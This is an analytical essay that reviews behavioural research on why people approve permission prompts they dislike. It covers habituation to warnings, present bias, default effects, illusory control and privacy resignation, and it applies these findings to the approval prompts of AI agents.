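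## The view that repetition dulls attention

Worried users may take a little more care over each approval prompt, but research on computer warnings gives reason to expect this care to fade. If users approve prompts quickly because of habituation, their approval is poor evidence of what they want, and their behaviour can differ from their concerns even when researchers measure both well.

### The marks of habituation

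In 1966 the psychologists Thompson and Spencer compiled nine characteristics of habituation, which Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation* lists. Psychologists have changed the list little since. Rankin and colleagues revised it in 2009, adding a tenth characteristic, and Uribe-Bahamonde, Becerra and colleagues (2019) quote this version in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*.

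People who live beside a railway line can illustrate the main features of habituation. Their response to the trains falls with repetition, often quickly at first and then more slowly. It recovers at least partly after a break, so a resident who returns from a fortnight's holiday hears the trains again. After several such breaks, the response fades faster each time. The response also declines faster when stimuli are weak or frequent, and may not decline at all when they are very intense. Habituation can spread to similar stimuli, which psychologists call generalisation, so the resident may sleep through a new tram that sounds much like the trains. An unfamiliar horn may still wake the resident, and may also make them notice the ordinary trains again for a while, which is called dishabituation.

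Psychologists agree more on these facts than on their cause. One theory is that the brain stores a model of the stimulus and responds less to anything that matches it. Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues prefer a numerical model by Allan Wagner, which treats the memory of a stimulus as a large set of elements. In their example, a stimulus activates 80% of the elements that are at rest. At each moment after that, 10% of the active elements enter a refractory state, in which the stimulus cannot activate them, and 2% of the refractory ones return to rest. After 32 moments, only about 48% of the elements are at rest, so a second presentation produces about half as much activity as the first. After a much longer wait, nearly all are at rest again and the response recovers. The model attributes longer-lasting habituation to the setting. Someone who has come to expect a stimulus in a particular place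 responds weakly there even to its first appearance on a new day.

Much of the classic evidence comes from simple reflexes, such as a rat's startle response. Clicking "Allow" is more complicated, so researchers have had to test whether it follows the same pattern.

### Tiredness, false alarms and habit

Careless approval can have causes other than repetition, such as tiredness. Tired people respond less to everything, including things they have never seen, so researchers can test for tiredness by showing something new. If the response returns, the person was not too tired to respond.

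The "crying wolf" effect, in which people learn that a warning is usually false, is harder to rule out. Someone who has seen thirty virus warnings and never had a virus may reasonably conclude that the next warning is false too. A night's sleep should not undo this change of belief. Habituation requires no such belief and can happen without the person's awareness. Changing a warning's appearance does not separate the two explanations perfectly, because a person may take an unfamiliar design for a new kind of warning with no record of false alarms.

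Habituation is also distinct from habit, which is a learned action set off by a cue, such as clicking the bottom-right button because that has always closed the box. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, place habituation at the attention stage and habit at the behaviour stage. A person can have both, and an observer may not be able to tell either from earned trust.

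### Consent dialogs that look like licence agreements

In *Trained to accept?*, a field experiment, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed each of 80,000 users of an online privacy tool one of twelve versions of a consent dialog. Users consented less often when the request was polite or when the wording of the buttons made clear that the decision was voluntary. The effect of politeness was a surprise, because social psychologists had found that it makes people more willing to agree.

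Böhme and Köpsell suggest that people had become used to end-user licence agreements, the long contracts they must accept before installing software. The more a dialog looked like one of these, the more blindly users accepted it. A polite dialog with a real choice looked different, so more people stopped to think, and some refused. The researchers recorded how long users took to answer and whether they opened the online help, to distinguish considered answers from automatic ones.

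The effect of the design is convincing because the experiment was large and involved real users. The habituation explanation is less certain because the researchers inferred users' long experience with licence agreements rather than varying it. Users may also have accepted a dialog that resembled a licence agreement because they believed they had no choice. To separate habituation from that belief, researchers need to show people the same message repeatedly and measure how their responses change.

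### Five days in a brain scanner

Few early studies of computer warnings measured habituation well. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues reviewed eleven and found that all of them observed people only once, not over several days, and that seven inferred habituation without measuring it. In one, by Krol and colleagues, 81% of participants ignored a download warning, and 56% of those blamed their daily exposure to warnings. These self-reports are weak evidence because people may not notice their own habituation. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested habituation more directly by changing the text of a dialog after people had seen it many times in quick succession. Only 14% noticed the change immediately.

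*From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016), by a group centred on Brigham Young University, tested a polymorphic warning, one that keeps changing its appearance. The researchers scanned the brains of 25 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. In regions related to attention, the response to changing warnings fell less with repetition than the response to ordinary ones. Mouse movements showed the same pattern in a second experiment, with 80 people at their own computers. The four variations that held attention best were a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle and a zoom.

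Vance and colleagues then scanned 15 people once a day for five days. Each person saw 40 security warnings four times a day, half of them always identical and half in changing forms, and rated how severe each one was. They also saw new pictures of ordinary software, which allowed the researchers to separate habituation from tiredness. Participants' eyes came to rest on each image an average of 9.1 times on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth. Attention recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. Attention to the changing warnings fell more slowly.

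The pattern matches several classic signs of habituation. But the sample was small, and viewing 260 images a day in a scanner is unusual. A person can also glance only briefly at a familiar warning and still obey it.

### Three weeks in an app store

To see whether behaviour changes too, Vance and colleagues built an app store and asked students to download, install and rank three apps from it every weekday for three weeks. The students used their own Android phones and believed that the store had no connection with the researchers. Before each download, a message listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers told the students to reject any app that asked to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data. They used a quiz to check that the students had understood.

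The analysis covers 102 students, who saw an average of 4.7 messages a day. The message always looked the same for 55 of them and rotated through 16 designs for the other 47. At the start, both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the rejection rate was 55% among students who saw the unchanging design and 76% among those who saw the changing one.

In the study's statistical model, each additional message cut the odds of rejecting a risky app by about 2.7% when the design stayed the same, and by about 1.2% when it changed. The average student saw 71 messages. At 2.7% per message, that lowers the odds of rejection from about 8 to 1 down to 1.2 to 1, so the share of risky apps rejected falls from 89% to 54%.

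The decline was 32 percentage points in the group that saw the same design each time and 11 points in the group that saw a changing design. Only the appearance of the message differed between the groups, so this is good evidence that inattention caused much of the decline, unless students took each new design for a new kind of warning. Students could also have learned that the warnings were false, since no risky app harmed them, and they may have grown tired of looking for another app whenever they rejected one. But these conditions were the same in both groups, so they don't explain the difference. The 11-point decline that remained with the changing design could reflect slower habituation or a growing belief that nothing bad would happen.

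The experiment was more realistic than one done in a scanner, but it was still artificial. The students had an assigned task, and the four risky permissions do not exist in Android. The experiment also lasted only three weeks, so it cannot show whether a changing design still works after a year.

### How routine notices weaken rare warnings

If habituation spreads to similar stimuli, people may ignore a warning they have never seen before. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) tested this in *The Fog of Warnings*. They paid 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a box showed participants how they were doing, and they had to click "continue" to dismiss it. Each person also saw either one of four imitation security messages or, as a control, a picture of a yellow duck. Half saw it after their first picture, before any feedback boxes, and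 the other half saw it after 14 feedback boxes.

The table converts the odds in the researchers' model into percentages. About 60 people saw each message at each point.

| Security message | Resemblance to the routine box | Clicked through when it came first | Clicked through after 14 routine boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for the user's location | Very close | 25% | 46% |
| Request to install a browser add-on | Close | 25% | 39% |
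| Offer to save a program file | Slight | 3% | 3% |
| Offer to open a spreadsheet with macros | Slight | 13% | 8% |

Click-through clearly increased only for the location request. The rise for the add-on just passes a one-sided statistical test, and the fall for the spreadsheet could easily be chance. Still, click-through rose only for the two messages that looked like the routine box. People reacted to the duck at about the same speed whether they saw it early or late, which counts against tiredness as an explanation. Practice is harder to rule out. The researchers concede that participants may have learned where and when to click, and this practice would help most with a box that looked familiar.

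A later paper with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), reports two field experiments and another fMRI study. It argues that habituation can spread in this way even when people can consciously tell a security warning from an ordinary notice, and that making warnings look different from notices or require a different response reduces the problem. This matters for companies that make agents. If a harmless request to rename a file looks just like a request to delete a folder, each rename request may make the user a little less likely to read the delete request.

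### Warnings that people do heed

Even so, people do not always ignore warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analyzed data on more than 25 million security warnings shown by the Firefox and Chrome browsers. Users continued past only a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites, and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of Firefox's SSL warnings, which appear when a browser cannot establish a trustworthy connection to a site, but 70% of Chrome's.

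Differences between the browsers' users may explain part of that contrast, but design matters too. Google later redesigned Chrome's SSL warning to steer people towards the safe choice, and the share who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%, so habituation cannot be the only reason people ignore warnings.

These figures are still compatible with habituation. Most people rarely see a malware warning, and they should habituate least to rare, alarming messages. Akhawe and Felt did not follow individuals over many warnings, but they found that users heeded the most common SSL error least, and took this as a sign of warning fatigue. Users can also heed a warning without reading it. People who click whatever is most prominent are protected when that button is "Back to safety", but sites can exploit the same tendency by making "Accept all" prominent.

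### Less attention or a weaker wish for control

Experiments on warnings show that people pay less attention to repeated messages and obey them less. They do not show that people come to want less control, and some of their results suggest otherwise. After three weeks in the app store, students still cared about the risky permissions, rating their concern at 6.03 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.97 for harmless ones. By then, those who saw the unchanging message were accepting 45% of the risky apps. The researchers did not ask about concern at the start, so it may have fallen from a higher level, and the instructions had told students that these permissions were dangerous.

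The Batman experiment gives similar evidence over a few minutes. People who saw a security message after 14 routine boxes reported much the same pattern of concern as people who saw it first, but more of them clicked through the location request.

Even without repetition, users can also click on options they don't want. Machuletz and Böhme (2019), in *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, showed cookie dialogs to 150 university students in two countries. Those who saw a default button accepted cookies for more purposes than a control group did. They were also worse at recalling what they had chosen and regretted it more often. Their regret suggests that the button led them to accept more without changing what they wanted.

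Habituation theory allows attention and feeling to change separately. Uribe-Bahamonde and colleagues point out that one stimulus causes several kinds of response, which may habituate at different rates, and that repeating an unpleasant stimulus can strengthen the emotional response to it. A user could therefore look at an agent's prompts less over time while disliking them more.

There is much less evidence that exposure weakens the wish for control itself. The app-store and Batman experiments measured concern only once, at the end, so neither could detect a change in it. Concern might fade over time, because a person who no longer notices an agent's requests has fewer reminders that there is anything to refuse, but this is conjecture.

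A better test would survey the same people before a technology arrived and repeatedly afterwards. Suppose a city installed face-recognition cameras in some railway stations a year before the others and surveyed the same passengers throughout. If acceptance grew faster where the cameras came first, exposure would be a likely cause. But passengers might have come to accept the cameras for reasons other than habituation, such as seeing them help catch thieves or giving up hope of getting rid of them. The city could learn more by removing the cameras for six months and then reinstalling them. Renewed objections would suggest habituation, while lasting acceptance would better fit a real change of mind.

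## The view that people want control but choose badly

A user can want control, read a permission prompt properly and still make a choice they would not defend a week later. On the bounded rationality view, this happens for three reasons. *Privacy in Electronic Commerce and the Economics of Immediate Gratification* (Acquisti, 2004) applies them to privacy. People lack information, such as who will end up with their data. They cannot process all the information they do have, for instance to work out their chance of identity theft five years from now. Even when they know the best course, they may put it off. All three problems can affect a user's choice at the first prompt, whereas habituation takes repetition.

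### Present bias

Present bias is a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. Economists model it by multiplying the value of future outcomes by a factor between 0 and 1. A factor of 1 means no present bias. With a factor of 0.7, a person treats a future loss of 10 as a loss of 7.

Suppose a user who skips a check on an agent saves effort worth 5 now but faces an expected loss of 6 later. The user weighs later losses at 0.7 of their full value.

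| When the user decides | Convenience of skipping | Later expected cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the prompt | 5 | 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 | Skip the check |
| Some days before | 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 | 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 | Do the check |

The user learns nothing new between the two decisions, and the risk stays the same. If a pollster asks on Sunday, the user sincerely says they will check the agent's work on Monday, but when Monday comes they skip it. Anyone with a factor below about 0.83 (5 divided by 6) would do the same.

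Acquisti gives a longer example of how such delays can build up. A person can buy privacy protection for 5 in the first period, 6 in the second or 8 in the third. Going without it in those periods brings an expected loss of 7, 9 or 15 in the following period. A person without present bias buys at once. A person with a present-bias factor of 0.5 counts future losses at half their value, so they wait in the first period because 3.5 is less than 5. They wait again in the second period, because 4.5 is less than 6, and in the third, because 7.5 is less than 8, so they never buy.

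That person is naive, meaning they do not foresee their own delays. Someone who does foresee them buys in the second period, because they know they would not buy in the third and would then face the loss of 15. Knowing about their present bias shortens the delay, but they still put off buying once, because paying 6 later feels like paying 3.

Acquisti's numbers are hypothetical, and his model shows only that present bias could produce a gap between concern and behaviour. Cofone found that people favoured flexibility over commitment, which is some evidence against this explanation. But people who are unaware of their own present bias would see no need for a commitment, so his finding is weak evidence about them.

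Present bias also explains a steady gap between the control people want and the control they use better than it explains a growing one. A user whose present-bias factor stays at 0.7 skips the same check on day 1 and day 200. If users check less over time, something else must be changing, such as a workload that makes each saved minute worth more.

### Small risks that add up

If each approval independently has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one of n approvals causes harm is 1 − 0.999^n. That is about 10% for 100 approvals, 63% for 1,000, and 95% for 3,000. A developer who approves 200 prompts a day reaches 1,000 in one working week.

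Acquisti argues that people are bad at judging risks of this kind. He cites the psychologist Paul Slovic's work on young smokers, who know that smoking is dangerous in the long run but do not fully grasp how the small risk of each cigarette adds up. The risks of revealing personal data are harder still to judge because others can combine separate pieces of it. Thousands of people may share someone's birthday or home town, but far fewer share both, so revealing both can be riskier than the separate risks suggest.

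However, a user who weighs the expected harm of each approval against the effort of reading the prompt will decide correctly without working out the total risk over 1,000 approvals. The mistake is to round a 0.1% risk down to zero and treat every approval as safe. If each harm costs $500, a user should expect to lose $500 over 1,000 approvals. Users can make the same mistake when they switch on auto-approve, if they picture one harmless action while accepting thousands.

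The 63% figure also depends on the approvals being independent. If an agent files the same type of claim with the same shop 1,000 times, the claims may nearly all be safe or nearly all be faulty, and the chance of at least one harm may be much lower than 63%. Slovic's evidence is about cigarettes, so it would take a separate experiment to find out whether users of agents misjudge their approvals in the same way.

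### Preferences that depend on the starting point

Explanations based on present bias or neglect of small risks rest on the assumption that people know what they want. In *Privacy and Behavioral Economics*, Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein question this. They write that people are often unsure of their privacy preferences, that their concerns vary with context, and that companies and governments can manipulate those concerns.

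In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) tested how much people's privacy choices depend on how the options are presented. At a shopping mall near Pittsburgh, their assistants offered women a gift card for completing a survey about spending, and 349 took part. Most chose between a $10 card that kept their purchases separate from their name and a $12 card that linked the two. Some of these shoppers received one card and could swap it for the other, while the rest picked a card from a list.

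| Starting point | Share who took the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Had the anonymous card and could swap it | 52.1% |
| Had no card, anonymous card listed first | 42.2% |
| Had no card, identified card listed first | 26.7% |
| Had the identified card and could swap it | 9.7% |

All these shoppers had the same two options, and the researchers assigned their starting cards at random, so the figures allow a rough estimate of how many had a firm preference. At most 10% would have chosen the anonymous card whichever card they started with, and at most 48% would have chosen the extra $2 either way. For the other 42% or more, the choice depended on which card they started with. The order of the list had a smaller effect, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, since 95.7% of a separate group chose a $12 anonymous card over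 a $10 identified one.

Shoppers who started with the anonymous card were in effect selling their privacy for $2, while those who started with the identified card were buying it. Acquisti and colleagues estimate that shoppers valued privacy about 5.5 times as highly when selling as when buying, compared with about 2.9 times on average for ordinary goods. Winegar and Sunstein (2019), in *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, found an even larger gap in a survey of 2,416 Americans. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep their data private but would want $80 to give access to it. Nobody in that survey had to pay, so the exact amounts mean little. Still, an economist who used the $5 figure as the value of privacy could reach a very different conclusion about whether people care about it than one who used the $80 figure.

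A default setting resembles the card a shopper already holds. Acquisti and colleagues say their result supports earlier findings by Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002) on how strongly defaults affect privacy decisions. People sometimes keep a default because changing it is a nuisance, as with some cookie banners. That can hardly explain why shoppers kept their gift cards, because both bins were within arm's reach and a swap took seconds.

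An agent's default settings might therefore matter even if users could change them with one click. If an agent starts with every permission switched on, users have to give up convenience to get control, whereas if it starts by asking about everything, they already have control and would have to give it up for convenience. One would expect more users to end up with control in the second case, although the available settings are the same.

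Acquisti and colleagues also suggest that the effect could reinforce itself, because people who feel they have little privacy value it less, give more of it away, and then feel they have even less. If control over AI works in the same way, users may not only fail to use the control they have but also come to want less of it. Each shopper made only one choice, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect reinforces itself.

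### How a feeling of control affects caution

Drivers who wear seat belts tend to drive more recklessly, which cancels some of the benefit. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, in *Misplaced Confidences* (2013), suspected that privacy controls have a similar effect. They asked 132 students to answer questions for a profile on a planned campus website. They told some students that the site would publish every profile, and others that it would publish a random half. The second group faced half the risk of exposure but answered only 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group. The researchers think the lottery made students feel less in control of what became public.

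In a second experiment, with 200 students, the researchers told some of them that teaching staff could also see the site. This made students clearly less willing to answer intrusive questions when publication depended on a lottery, but made little difference when publication was certain. Students who felt in control of releasing their answers seem to have thought less about who would read them.

The third experiment asked 134 students about behavior such as stealing, lying and taking drugs. Some read that answering a question gave the researchers permission to publish the answer. Others could choose whether to give permission by ticking a box, and they released more. Everyone given a single box for the whole survey ticked it. When the researchers also asked one group for permission to publish their gender, age and country of birth, everyone agreed to all three, although these details make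 a person much easier to identify.

The lottery result has another possible explanation: a profile is less worth writing if nobody may ever see it. To check this, the researchers counted the words in students' longer answers and found no significant difference between the groups. They concede that there is no objective standard for how much the students should have revealed. They can show, however, that students responded to a tick box that did not make publication any safer, but not to the risk of being identified.

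Even a little control over an algorithm can also make people more willing to rely on it. In the first study in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), 288 people predicted how high-school students had ranked on a maths test, earning up to $5 for accuracy. The researchers offered them a statistical model and told them its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who had to accept the forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use the model, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

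A second study, with 816 people online, varied how much participants could adjust the model's forecasts. When they could not adjust them at all, 47% chose to use the model. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% did. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can barely reduce an average error of 17.5, yet almost as many people chose the model with that limit as with a limit of 10. Participants apparently wanted some control but cared little about how much they had.

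*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same result from an experiment in which 280 people forecast bicycle rentals for money. The share who chose to use the model rose from 51.1% to 73.9% when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 50 bikes. Showing people how the model reached its forecasts had no significant effect on that share.

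In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who could adjust the model made smaller errors and earned more, so relying on it was a good decision. The studies show that a little control makes people more accepting, but not that it harms them. Being able to make equally small adjustments might also lead people to accept a bad system, but neither team tested this.

Control does not always make people more trusting. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) reports that people whose only role is to correct a system's mistakes may underrate its accuracy and trust it less. People who feel that their feedback changes nothing can become more frustrated than if they had no say. A user who keeps having to reject an agent's bad suggestions may therefore become more watchful.

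In a survey for *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), 78.9% of participants wanted some influence over system prompts, the standing instructions that shape how a chatbot behaves, but some found full control overwhelming. It may be sensible to want only limited control, as long as users know what that control covers. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that a person can keep the final choice over whether to use an AI's output without controlling the resulting action. For example, a user who can only send or discard an agent's finished email may have had no say in what the agent was trying to achieve.

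### An experiment on AI with money at stake

Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, tested whether the risk of a data leak deters people from using AI. They gave 610 people a choice between a standard basket of products worth 20 coins and a basket personalised by AI worth 35 (50 coins were worth $1). To get the AI basket, people had to submit personal data, which might leak to a pricing algorithm and cost them 30 coins later in the experiment. In a neutral version, people also submitted data, but the possible 30-coin loss came from a random surcharge instead of a leak. Half the participants knew that the chance of the loss was 30%, and the other half knew only that it was between 10% and 50%.

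| Cause of the possible loss | Chose AI, chance known to be 30% | Chose AI, chance between 10% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Random surcharge | About 50% | 56% |
| Leak of data on preferences, such as attitude to risk | About 50% | 42% |
| Leak of gender, age and income range | About 50% | 34% |

The threat of a leak deterred people from using the AI only when its probability was vague. The financial loss was the same in every condition, so people who rejected the AI because of a leak must have objected to something besides the money. This counts against the view that people do not care about privacy, because the same participants would have looked indifferent if the researchers had tested only the known risk.

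Rational participants could also produce this result. Suppose that a participant dislikes the risk of a leak as much as losing 3 coins. With a known 30% risk, they value the AI basket at 35 − 9 − 3 = 23 coins, which beats 20. If the vague range makes them fear a 45% risk, they value it at 35 − 13.5 − 3 = 18.5, so they refuse. Someone equally pessimistic about the random surcharge would value the basket at 21.5 and accept. The first participant has a stable preference and gets the arithmetic right, but believes the risk is higher when the range is vague. Erlei and colleagues suggest this kind of pessimism as one possible explanation.

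Participants could also bid for a label guaranteeing no leak in a second round. People who had chosen the AI bid 17.7 coins on average, more than the 13.6 others bid and more than the 15 the AI basket added. They seemed willing to pay a lot for protection against a risk they had just accepted, but people in the neutral version made similar bids to avoid the surcharge. Much of the demand may therefore have been for certainty, or participants may have found the bidding confusing.

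A leak cost real money, but only 60 cents. The loss also came within the same session, so the experiment does not test present bias, which concerns losses that come later.

### Predictions that could prove the view wrong

With so many biases to choose from, a researcher can explain almost any choice after the event. They can attribute approving an action to present bias, refusing it to fear of vague risks, and leaving the settings alone to the influence of the default. The effect of vague risks, for example, is hard to predict. Erlei and colleagues cite a study by Acquisti and Grossklags (2005) in which people valued their data less when they were unsure who would receive it, the opposite of what one would expect if people avoid vague risks. When Erlei and colleagues registered the plans for their own experiment, they did not predict whether vague odds would raise or lower the use of AI,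 because earlier research was inconclusive.

The view becomes testable when researchers say beforehand which change will alter people's choices. For instance:

- If present bias matters, more users should choose close supervision when they set Monday's rules on Friday than when they set them on Monday.
- If users neglect accumulated risk, more should ask for checks when they read "63% over 1,000 approvals" than when they read "0.1% per approval".
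- If starting points matter, more users should keep permission prompts when the prompts are on by default, even if switching them off takes one click.
- If a feeling of control lowers caution, users should hand over more to an agent after getting a setting that does not reduce the risk.

If users' choices did not change, that would be evidence against the mechanism in question. The last two mechanisms have the stronger evidence so far. Acquisti and colleagues set out to test whether people would value privacy more when they already had it than when they had to pay for it, and found that they did. In a preregistered study, Bohlen and colleagues confirmed the effect of adjustable forecasts. To test present bias, a researcher would need to measure each person's present-bias factor in another task, such as choosing between money now and more money later, and then use it to predict who will skip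 checks. Choosing a factor of 0.7 after someone has skipped a check would not be evidence of present bias. Acquisti called for controlled experiments over time because surveys alone could not settle the matter.

Even a successful prediction would not show that people choose badly. Acquisti and Grossklags warn that evidence of bias does not necessarily mean people act against their own interests. The shoppers in Pittsburgh were inconsistent as a group, but neither gift card was the wrong one to take. In the forecasting studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, bad choices can be measured clearly by the money people lost through inaccurate forecasts, and people lost money by insisting on too much control. Most people in the first study who could not adjust the model rejected it, and those who relied on their own forecasts usually did worse.

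## The view that people still want control but no longer expect it

A shopper who gives an email address at the till may dislike tracking and know roughly what the shop will do with the address, but believe that refusing would change nothing because the shop will learn about them some other way. People who give in for this reason are resigned, but they can still pay full attention to a request and reason well about it. If they are right that refusing is useless, giving up is sensible.

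A resigned shopper and a contented one both hand over the address, so researchers cannot tell them apart by watching. They have to ask.

### Telling resignation from contentment

*The Tradeoff Fallacy*, by Turow, Hennessy and Draper, reports a telephone survey of 1,506 American internet users in early 2015. The researchers counted people as resigned if they agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could find out about them online and that they had come to accept having little of it. Interviewers read these two statements in random order among others so that respondents would not connect them.

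For *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (2023), Turow, Lelkes and colleagues put much the same statements to 2,014 people in August and September 2022. The published percentages also show the sizes of the groups that were not resigned.

| Group | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Want control and feel they have little (resigned) | 58% | 74% |
| Want control and do not say they have little | 26% | 17% |
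| Feel they have little control and do not say they want it | 7% | 5% |
| Agree with neither statement | 9% | 4% |

Few people both felt they had little control and were content with that. On these figures, a company would usually be wrong to take its customers' silence for contentment.

The measure is loose, however. Nearly everyone says they want control, so whether a respondent counts as resigned depends almost entirely on their answer to the other statement. If the two answers were unrelated, about 55% of people would have agreed with both statements in 2015 and 72% in 2022, which is close to what the surveys found. Resigned people are therefore hardly a distinct type, since they are mostly just the people who think they have little control.

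Neither statement measures whether people have stopped trying to protect their data. In the 2022 survey, only 46% agreed that trying makes no difference. Far fewer people would count as resigned if the definition required this belief.

Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data* presents the change from 58% in 2015 to 74% in 2022 as a large increase in resignation. Some of the increase may be real, but the survey method also changed, from telephone interviews for everyone in 2015 to online responses from 95% of respondents in 2022. The wording may have changed too. The 2022 report gives the second statement as "come to accept" in its text but "come to believe" in its table, and people can believe that they have little control without accepting it.

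### Whether resignation explains what people do

The 2015 survey also asked people to imagine that their usual supermarket offered discounts in exchange for collecting information about their grocery purchases, and 43% said they would accept. Turow and colleagues report that 57% of those who accepted were resigned, while 32% supported such trade-offs in principle. They conclude that people who give up data for discounts are more likely to do so out of resignation than after weighing the benefits and drawbacks.

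The figures do not support that conclusion. Resigned people made up 57% of those who took the deal and 58% of the whole sample, so they were no more likely than anyone else to accept. The researchers themselves found that accepting discounts was uncorrelated with resignation (−0.01) but strongly correlated with support for trade-offs (0.56).

Acceptance also fell as the supermarket's inferences became more personal. When the interviewer said the store would work out whether the shopper tended to buy low-fat food, 33% still accepted, but only 19% did when it would work out their racial or ethnic background. People who thought marketers would learn everything anyway would have had little reason to start refusing because an inference was more personal.

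The 2022 survey gives resignation more support. This time 47% took the supermarket deal, and 81% of them were resigned, compared with 74% of the whole sample. So about 51% of resigned people accepted the deal, compared with 34% of everyone else. But half of those who accepted believed in trade-offs, so at least 31% of them were both resigned and in favour of trade-offs. Many people apparently think both that they have lost control of their data and that a discount is a fair price for some of it.

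In 2015, people who knew more about marketers' practices were more likely to be resigned. In 2022, 84% of people with more than a bachelor's degree were resigned, compared with 70% of those with a high-school education or less. Ignorance therefore does not explain resignation well. Perhaps people who understand the data trade see more clearly how little they can do about it.

### Cynicism as a way of coping

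In the surveys, resignation is a belief about the world. *Privacy Cynicism* (Hoffmann, Lutz and Ranzini, 2016) describes a related attitude that also makes life easier for the person who holds it. The paper defines privacy cynicism as uncertainty, powerlessness and mistrust about how online services handle personal data, which make protecting that data seem futile.

Someone who fears what a social network does with their data but uses the network anyway may feel the discomfort that psychologists call cognitive dissonance. If they decide that protection is useless, the conflict goes away, because they can blame the company for any harm and see no point in changing their privacy settings. Trust can also make people comfortable with a service they cannot check, but cynical users like this one expect the company to treat them badly.

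Hoffmann and colleagues looked for this attitude in focus groups with 96 internet users in Berlin and Frankfurt in September 2014, and in online discussions the following month. One participant admitted to being careless with data because hiding one's tracks would take extreme measures: "You would have to become some kind of dropout living in the mountains." Some skilled computer users were cynical too, although the researchers had expected people with few computer skills to be the most cynical. One skilled user, who worked on other people's computers, said that only the inexperienced could believe their data was secure.

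The researchers searched the transcripts for statements that fitted the concept, so these discussions show that some people reason this way, but not how many do or whether cynicism makes people less careful. A later study by the same team found that German internet users did not consider privacy protection entirely futile (summarised in Grant, *Data Capitalism and the User*, 2021).

A control that works should bring people back if they gave up because protection does not work. But if they gave up because doing so is comfortable, a working control would take away their excuse, and they might find another one or ignore the control.

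### The claim that companies encourage resignation

In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) argue that resignation is a rational response to surveillance and that routine corporate practices encourage it. *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car* (2026) lists the practices they identify, including complicated privacy policies, offers of superficial control and an emphasis on convenience.

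Draper gives an example of superficial control in the Policy & Internet interview *We aren't "rational actors" when it comes to privacy*. A social network lets users choose who sees a photo, but gives them little say over what the company does with the data attached to the photo or the record of who liked it. Users feel in charge, and when something goes wrong they may blame whoever chose the settings. Draper adds that people who can barely manage their privacy may come to accept bad practices as inevitable, whether or not the difficulty is deliberate.

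That claim is more cautious than the word "cultivation" suggests, and easier to defend. Companies benefit when customers give up, but that doesn't prove they planned it. Privacy policies are long partly because lawyers write them for legal purposes. Some of those lawyers told Turow that they had not designed the policies for ordinary people to understand. Turow and colleagues cite an estimate that reading every policy one meets online would take 25 days a year. Someone who gives up on reading them is responding sensibly to the workload, whatever the companies intended.

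If the workload causes resignation, reducing it should help. *Privy* (2026) describes a test of software that turns privacy policies into practical guidance for using one's rights with a particular service. Participants who struggled on their own often completed the same tasks with help. The paper concludes that resignation comes partly from systems that demand too much effort, not only from people's attitudes. However, the participants were carrying out tasks for a study, and a resigned person at home would first have to think the software was worth opening.

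Most of this research observes people only once, so it cannot show how they became resigned. *From Neglect to Resignation* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed 31 smartphone users in China, with interviews in 2014, 2017, 2020 and 2023. Twenty-five completed the last round. At first, participants thought apps needed permissions in order to work, as a map needs their location. Later, they became suspicious when advertisements and recommendations reflected their activity on other platforms, and some separated their accounts or fed the apps misleading signals. Eventually they realised that AI could combine ordinary traces into a profile of who they were and how they lived. Guarding any single permission then seemed pointless, and they became resigned.

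This sequence differs from habituation, in which users notice requests less and less. These people became more aware of what requests involved, including those they had granted years before. The study is small, and the researchers recruited participants partly through their own social networks. China's largest apps combine messaging, payments and other services, which makes them unusually hard to leave, so the sequence might be less common where people can switch more easily.

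### Resignation about AI

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of American adults. In the survey, 57% felt they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, 30% felt they had some and 13% felt they had a lot. 61% wanted more control over how it was used, up from 55% in 2024. Another 17% were comfortable with the control they had, and 21% were not sure.

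These answers are strong evidence that Americans as a whole were not losing their wish for control over AI as its use grew, but weaker evidence that they were resigned. The 61% and the 57% may be largely different people, since the share of respondents who both felt they had little control and wanted more could be as low as 18% or as high as 57%. Pew also did not ask whether people expected to get more control, so its results do not distinguish those who were resigned from those who wanted more control and expected to get it.

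In interviews and open-ended answers, some users express resignation about AI. One user in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) wrote, "At some point, I gave up." *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) reports that 121 participants (34.2%) questioned whether a chatbot's privacy controls would work as promised. Forty of them also said that such controls would make them more honest with the chatbot, which suggests that they wanted the protection even though they doubted it would work.

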